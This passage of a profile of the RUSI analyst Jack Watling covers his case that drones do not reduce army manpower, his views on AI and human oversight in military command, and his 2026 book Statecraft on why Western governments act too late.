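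Watling is careful about how much NATO should copy from Ukraine. In the 2025 paper he pointed out that Ukraine was using its third or fourth wave of troops to defend a long front, while NATO was preparing its first wave for a possible fight with Russia in 2028. Fast jets, which rarely threaten troops at the front in Ukraine, could matter far more in such a war.

### Drones and the size of armies

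In November 2026 Watling and Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at RUSI, argued that an army with drones will not need fewer soldiers. RUSI's *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion* considers how a British light infantry battalion of 561 people could use drones for reconnaissance, attack, resupply and shooting down other drones. It finds that drones help a battalion to see, strike, survive and manoeuvre, but do not replace its infantry, mortars, anti-tank weapons or skilled scouts.

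One reason is that a drone needs a crew, and the crew needs support. Watling made this case most fully in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, published by War on the Rocks in February 2024. In June 2022 he had accompanied a Ukrainian unit that needed eight people and a convoy of vehicles to fly one autonomous drone over Russian positions. They had to drive into no-man's-land, set up an antenna and hold their position for several hours. The team needed an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. Further back, electronic warfare staff helped plan the route and analysts studied the pictures. Tollast made the same point to Forces News in *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel*, saying that the star pilot credited with killing 300 Russians is supported by radio experts and people digging positions.

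Drones also put a strain on support staff that rifles don't. Armies constantly have to replace lost drones, and the survivors go out of date. In *Mass Precision Strike*, Bronk and Watling (2024) estimated that a drone force has to update its software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks as the enemy learns to counter them. Justin Bronk is RUSI's airpower specialist, and the two had tested most types of military drone in NATO's arsenals. They complained that writers often credit a quadcopter costing about $2,500 with abilities that would cost at least $80,000. Adding range or payload requires a bigger battery, which requires a bigger airframe, which needs still more power. They wanted most types of drone in a specialist battalion that could plan flights and modify its own aircraft, with only some simpler types spread across the army. The 2026 paper discusses how an ordinary infantry battalion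 should use its share.

The British Army lacked counter-UAS, the ability to detect and stop enemy drones, "in any structured sense" when Watling and Bronk wrote RUSI's *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* in October 2024. No single weapon works against every drone, so they proposed layered defences. Every platoon would have detectors and jammers, companies would have better sensors, and battalions would have guns and interceptor drones. Brigades would control the use of radio frequencies and field directed-energy weapons, and divisions would combine all the information into one picture. Much of this is new work, and some of it falls to the infantry. When a seven-person Ukrainian section moves, one soldier in each three-person team watches the sky.

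The last reason is that some jobs still need a person present. In a 2024 article, Watling imagines a squad of 12 soldiers in three teams that receives a drone and a small robot vehicle with a machine gun. Two of the teams stay as they are, because the robot cannot storm a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners. The robot can do the third team's shooting, but one soldier has to look after it, and a second has to stay with them because nobody should be alone on a battlefield. The drone operator also needs a companion, because they cannot see their surroundings while wearing goggles, so the squad becomes far more lethal but stays about the same size.

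Watling accepts that grouping the robots together saves some manpower. Two soldiers could oversee a whole platoon's worth of robotic anti-tank weapons. But others have to repair the tracks, fix the software, tow the robots out of soft ground and keep watch while the two sleep. His historical example is the American Reaper drone, which seemed to save manpower at first. By the 2010s, as many as 150 people could be involved in keeping one on patrol, mostly because somebody had to interpret what it collected. Automated analysis has since brought the number down, though not to the level of the aerial reconnaissance that the Reaper replaced.

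His opponents are mostly military leaders who are short of recruits and hope that machines will fill the gap. Others expect the change to go further. In *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, an August 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, Andreas Urbanski considers a war fought mainly by machines, which would favour whoever could build millions of them. In November 2026 a Russian unit released footage that it said showed 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking its positions without any infantry. Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers* asked whether this was the future of warfare. If the footage is what the Russians say, Watling's claim that a robot cannot storm a trench looks a little dated. But the footage would not show that robots reduce the number of soldiers needed. Ukrainian crews drive many ground robots from the rear, while maintenance teams dig in further forward, so an attack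 without infantry may still need a lot of soldiers to support it.

Watling argues convincingly that adding drones does not make a unit smaller, but it is less clear that an army would still need as many units. If robots make a squad much more lethal, two squads might do what three did before. His squad example does not rule this out because it covers only the number of people in one squad, not the number of squads an army needs. His best answer is Ukraine, which by 2025 had built a belt of drones about 30 km deep, partly to make up for a shortage of soldiers. Russian troops in groups of two to five kept slipping through the gaps between its thinly held positions. Still, the drones helped an army short of infantry hold a very long front. They can apparently replace some soldiers for a while, but the defence is then more brittle.

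For Britain, Watling and Tollast recommend keeping the infantry strong and using drones for much of the battalion's reconnaissance, while preserving its snipers' and scouts' skills in concealment and observation. They also want drone crews to train routinely with everyone else, which is difficult. Tollast asked how soldiers could practise shooting at targets in every direction without breaking firing-range safety rules.

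### AI and human judgement

Watling has mostly treated AI as a way of handling information. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, Watling (2023) writes that long-range weapons endanger large headquarters, so staffs have to split into small, hidden groups that can't do all the work of a big headquarters by hand. Software would plan routes, draft staff papers, merge sensor reports and prioritise data for the limited bandwidth. So in headquarters he does expect automation to let fewer people do the job. In RUSI's *What the Armed Forces need to do to be ready* (2024), he suggests that AI could triage battlefield information and pass it to operators.

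Watling rejects the common demand that soldiers understand how an AI system reaches its judgements, because he thinks this would take far too much training. He also rejects another common demand, for a human "in the loop" who has to approve what the system does, because he thinks that for most tasks this would waste the time saved. He prefers a human "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, though he accepts that some processes require human judgement. For users to trust it, each tool should have a narrow purpose, produce results they can check, and warn them when missing data has made it less reliable.

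Checking results works well for tasks like route planning, where a bad route soon becomes obvious. It works less well for sorting intelligence, because an officer may never learn of a report that the software ranked too low.

The book also covers weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Smith's *Book Review* for the Australian Army Journal found Watling neither a technophile nor a Luddite on this subject, and noted that he warns about life-and-death decisions for which nobody is accountable. Watling's summary in *Avoiding the Reign of Artificial Stupidity* is that AI in war may be "a good servant" but would probably make "a terrible master".

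His doubts about autonomous weapons are also practical. In trials, he had watched unsupervised robots keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate. In August 2025, Ukrainian drone crews described similar practical limits to "pixel lock", software that steers an FPV drone (a small one flown through its own camera) onto a target in the last moments of flight. It helped against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas, air defence systems and other drones. One experienced commander said it was so much less effective against most other targets that his pilots would never use it while they still had a video link. This kind of software changes quickly, so that assessment may become outdated.

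## Public role since 2025 and the book Statecraft

Watling's title at RUSI is now Senior Research Fellow for Applied Military Sciences. Many biographies, including Engelsberg Ideas' *Jack Watling & Sidharth Kaushal* and his publisher's author page, still give the old one, Land Warfare. The title probably changed in the spring of 2026. RUSI's *Statecraft*, a notice for a talk about the book he published that March, uses the old title. By 18 June, the war historian Lawrence Freedman (2026) used the new one in *The Kremlin faces some very difficult choices later this year*.

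His job seems unchanged. RUSI does not explain the new title, and its profile describes his work in the same words as an Estonian conference's speaker page did in May 2025. He helps the British military develop concepts of operation (outlines of how a force would fight), assesses what future wars might look like, and studies current ones. According to Pan Macmillan's author page, he also works with the Ukrainian and American militaries and advises governments.

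Most of this advice is private, so its effects are hard to trace. One published example, listed on his RUSI profile, is *Ore to Ordnance*, an October 2024 report by RUSI and the Open Source Centre on Russia's artillery supply chain. It was meant to help government departments, and ideally several governments, work together to disrupt that chain. It is not clear whether any government changed its policy as a result.

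His work with parliamentary committees is also poorly documented. The Motivational Speakers Agency, which markets him, says he regularly advises government committees but gives no example. According to UK Parliament's *Deterrence in an age of Russian aggression*, a committee of both houses heard from three people from RUSI in June and July 2026, including its director-general, Rachel Ellehuus. Watling was not a witness, though he may have testified to other inquiries.

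The agency is also unreliable on his honours. It says that he won RUSI's Trench Gascoigne Prize, an essay competition, in 2023, but RUSI's *Trench Gascoigne Essay Prize 2023* names the winners as Turner Ruggi, an undergraduate, and Joe Reilly, a Royal Navy midshipman. The two categories were for people in full-time education and people with military careers, and Watling belonged to neither group. RUSI's *Trench Gascoigne Essay Prize 2026* lists the winners for 2018 to 2025, and he is not among them.

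The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, confirms that he was a Global Fellow in its Global Europe Program but gives no dates. The agency is the only source for the dates 2022 to 2025, which are plausible because the centre lists several of his works from 2024.

### Why governments act too late

*Statecraft: The New Rules of Power in a Divided World* came out on 19 March 2026. Watling had asked in *The Arms of the Future* how an army could still attack. In the new book he asks why Western governments so often fail to get what they want, despite having more money and stronger forces than most of their adversaries. Britain has published several strategies in the past decade, including the Integrated Review and the Strategic Defence Review. According to RUSI's notice for the talk, they often described the threats accurately but did not enable Britain to counter them.

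Watling blames the way governments organise their decisions. Robertson (2026), in *‘Statecraft’*, a review by a former Canadian diplomat, quotes his complaint that "the institutions presume stability". Small Wars Journal's *Jack Watling’s State Craft* (2026) quotes his explanation in more detail. Nothing forces ministers to decide about a problem until it comes to a head. It then crowds everything else out of the government's attention, usually when officials can do little except limit the damage. By the time they have the clear picture they were waiting for, most of their options have gone.

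He wants governments to first work out the range of possible outcomes, which he calls a cone, and sort them into those they must avoid, those they can tolerate and those they would most like. Next they would judge whether time is on their side. They would also watch for "inflection points", when the forces behind a trend shift and a government has to change its methods. A ceasefire in Ukraine would presumably be one, and it could favour either side, depending on who had prepared for it.

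No government can prepare for everything, so Watling also asks how a state can keep lower-priority efforts going in case one becomes urgent. This is probably the hardest part of his advice to follow, because those efforts take people and money from the priorities, and a finance ministry will want to know which ones to drop.

### The warning before the invasion

The book opens in Ukraine in February 2022. Washington and London had warned that Russia was about to invade, but most senior Ukrainians did not believe it. According to Freedman, Watling says they doubted it because other intelligence agencies disagreed with the Americans and the British, and because a full invasion looked foolish when Russia could have concentrated on Donbas. Freedman had also thought a full invasion would be foolish.

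In the interview, Watling said the Ukrainian assessment changed only when Russian units received their orders and began packing their equipment, about 72 hours before the attack. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy took longer to convince, which left around 48 hours for decisions.

Ukraine survived partly because eight years of war in the east had given it experienced reserves. Its military had also correctly judged that the Russian force was too small for its task, and the Russians performed so badly that Ukraine had time to mobilise. Watling thinks Ukraine came closer to defeat than people like to believe. On the route through Mykolaiv to Odesa, 15 Ukrainians were defending a causeway as a Russian brigade approached. They spread out through the village and talked on their radios about where to put their Javelin anti-tank missile teams. They had none, but the Russians were listening, decided that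 there were about 30 teams, and stopped. That gave the Ukrainians a day to mobilise people and move equipment south.

According to Robertson, Watling draws the lesson that good intelligence does little for a government that is not organised to take it in and act on it. The story supports him, but it is a slightly awkward opening for a book about the failings of NATO governments, because Ukraine's government was the one that discounted the warning. The American and British governments failed differently, since they saw the invasion coming but could not prevent it. Ukraine also decided extremely late and survived, thanks to its reserves and some luck, so the case supports spare capacity at least as well as it supports early decisions.

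Freedman describes Watling as convinced at the time that war was coming. In their paper that month, Watling and Reynolds were more guarded, ranking force as only Moscow's second choice. Watling may have become more certain in the last few days, or have been more certain in private than in print. Either way, the published warning was weaker than the one he now remembers.

### Weapons, ships and middle powers

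The chapter on arms covers the choice every state faces between a few very capable weapons and a larger number of ordinary ones. Small Wars Journal highlights Watling's example of the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia. Watling attributes Azerbaijan's victory to several capabilities that Armenia could not counter, and to a military with a clear plan and the training to use them together. Popular accounts often credit Azerbaijan's drones, but he argues that buying them alone would not have been enough, and he makes the same argument about equipment for British infantry.

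A weaker state can sometimes stop a stronger one from using the sea, even if it cannot use the sea freely itself. Strategists call this sea denial, as opposed to sea control. Ukraine achieved it in the Black Sea with intelligence, shore-launched missiles and explosive uncrewed boats. Robertson reports that Watling was careful about the limits of this success in an interview with Gideon Rachman of the Financial Times. Russian ships can still leave port and launch cruise missiles, but Ukraine has frustrated Russia's plans to land troops and blockade the coast.

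Iran has a similar advantage in the Strait of Hormuz, where it can spread missiles, mines, drones and uncrewed craft over great distances. A modern warship may be able to defend itself, but protecting a line of tankers is much harder. Watling thinks navies have spent heavily on fighting other navies and neglected their old job of guarding trade. He does not expect uncrewed boats to replace large ships. Ships in the North Atlantic need size, endurance and power, and their machinery breaks down. He also pointed out to The Economist that someone has to do damage control when a missile hits a ship.

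He advises middle powers such as Canada to stop letting the search for consensus delay decisions. He argues that "the best thing to do is to move" and that successful middle powers are decisive and opportunistic.

Robertson admires the book but objects to this part. A decisive government is not necessarily wise, and democracies deliberate because interests conflict and decisions need legitimacy. Russia's invasion illustrates the danger, since Moscow moved boldly on a badly mistaken view of Ukraine. Watling could reply that the Russians failed his other tests, because they had not planned for a range of outcomes and, as he and his co-authors had reported in 2022, had no fallback. In that case, though, moving early is good advice only for governments that already do the rest of what he recommends, and he complains that most of them don't.

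Other reviewers were warmer. Lawrence Cline, a retired US Army intelligence officer, highly recommended the book in Small Wars Journal, although he expected some readers to dispute its conclusions. In his Literary Review piece, *Putting the Grand Back in Strategy*, Porter called the book a rich survey and praised its restrained writing. He also asked whether it is still clear who "we" are, now that the United States has turned "predatory and coercive". This question is awkward for a book that treats NATO governments as having a common problem, because better procedures will not help the allies act together if they want different things.

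Porter accepts the premise that Beijing, Moscow and Tehran too often get the better of the West. Watling relies heavily on the 2022 invasion, but it fits that premise poorly because the worst planning was Russian. Pan Macmillan has announced an updated paperback of *Statecraft*, with a new foreword, for 4 February 2027.

### Russia and European defence in 2026

Watling applied much the same reasoning to Britain in a 2026 interview for Sitrep, a defence podcast. Forces News' *We must appear strong to our enemies* reports his view that a security crisis with Russia was plausible in 2027. Britain and France lead the Coalition of the Willing, a group of countries that has offered to send troops to Ukraine after a ceasefire. If the fighting stopped and the Russians judged that this force was hollow or would not fight, they might test it.

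He worried most that governments would talk aggressively before they were ready and so provoke the crisis they wanted to deter. If Britain says it will confront Russia but needs several years to build the forces, Moscow may conclude that Britain is hostile but still weak, and decide to act before Britain grows stronger.

The British Army had about 73,790 personnel, down from over 100,000 more than a decade earlier. According to Watling, Britain had tripled the ground forces it promised to NATO by offering a corps, which would need more troops than the whole army could deploy. He said Britain had to either fund its promises or tell its allies what it could really do. The government had also announced £200 million to prepare for the proposed force for Ukraine, but the Treasury reportedly left the Ministry of Defence to find the money. Estimates for the whole mission ran from £600 million to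 £800 million.

This danger is narrower than the war between Russia and NATO that he had discussed in 2025 as possible in 2028. It also depends on a ceasefire, because without one the coalition has no force in Ukraine for Russia to test. The two armies were still fighting in November 2026. His warning about the British army's size applies with or without a ceasefire, since Britain has made its promise to NATO whatever happens in Ukraine.

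Freedman's June headline, that the Kremlin faced very difficult choices later in the year, suggests that time was not simply on Russia's side either. This is compatible with Watling's warning about 2027, because a government under pressure may gamble rather than settle.

Watling does not think European governments can wait for American policy to change. According to Robertson, he told The Economist that the United States already wanted to concentrate on China, and to have Europe do more for its own defence, before Donald Trump's presidency. He told the broadcaster Andrew Keen that Trump was impulsive and good at making others react, but liable to break existing arrangements without knowing what outcome he wanted. If Watling is right about the longer trend, a more predictable president would make the change easier to manage but would not reverse it.

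### Advising armies and judging them

RUSI's *Military Sciences* states that its staff deal with armed forces, the defence industry and governments, up to senior leaders. Watling therefore assesses some of the institutions that he advises and that give him access. His profile mentions his work with the British military but not who pays for it or whether officers see his drafts. His reports on Ukraine disclose more, acknowledging the General Staff's help and, in one case, a security check before publication.

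Watling criticises the British government in public. Plenty of officers would like a bigger army, so his complaints that it is too small for its commitments are weak evidence of his independence. His argument that drones will not reduce the need for soldiers is better evidence, because it disappoints commanders who are short of recruits. So is his suggestion that Britain could promise NATO less. In *Statecraft* he criticises the Royal Navy's aircraft carriers, which Pan Macmillan describes as hardware that Britain "can barely support at sea".

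These examples show that he is willing to disagree with the people he works with, but not what he leaves out because a source or client has asked him to. His independence is hardest to judge on British concepts of operation, because he helps develop them and also writes publicly about how the army should fight. If he praised one he had worked on, readers would need him or RUSI to disclose his involvement.
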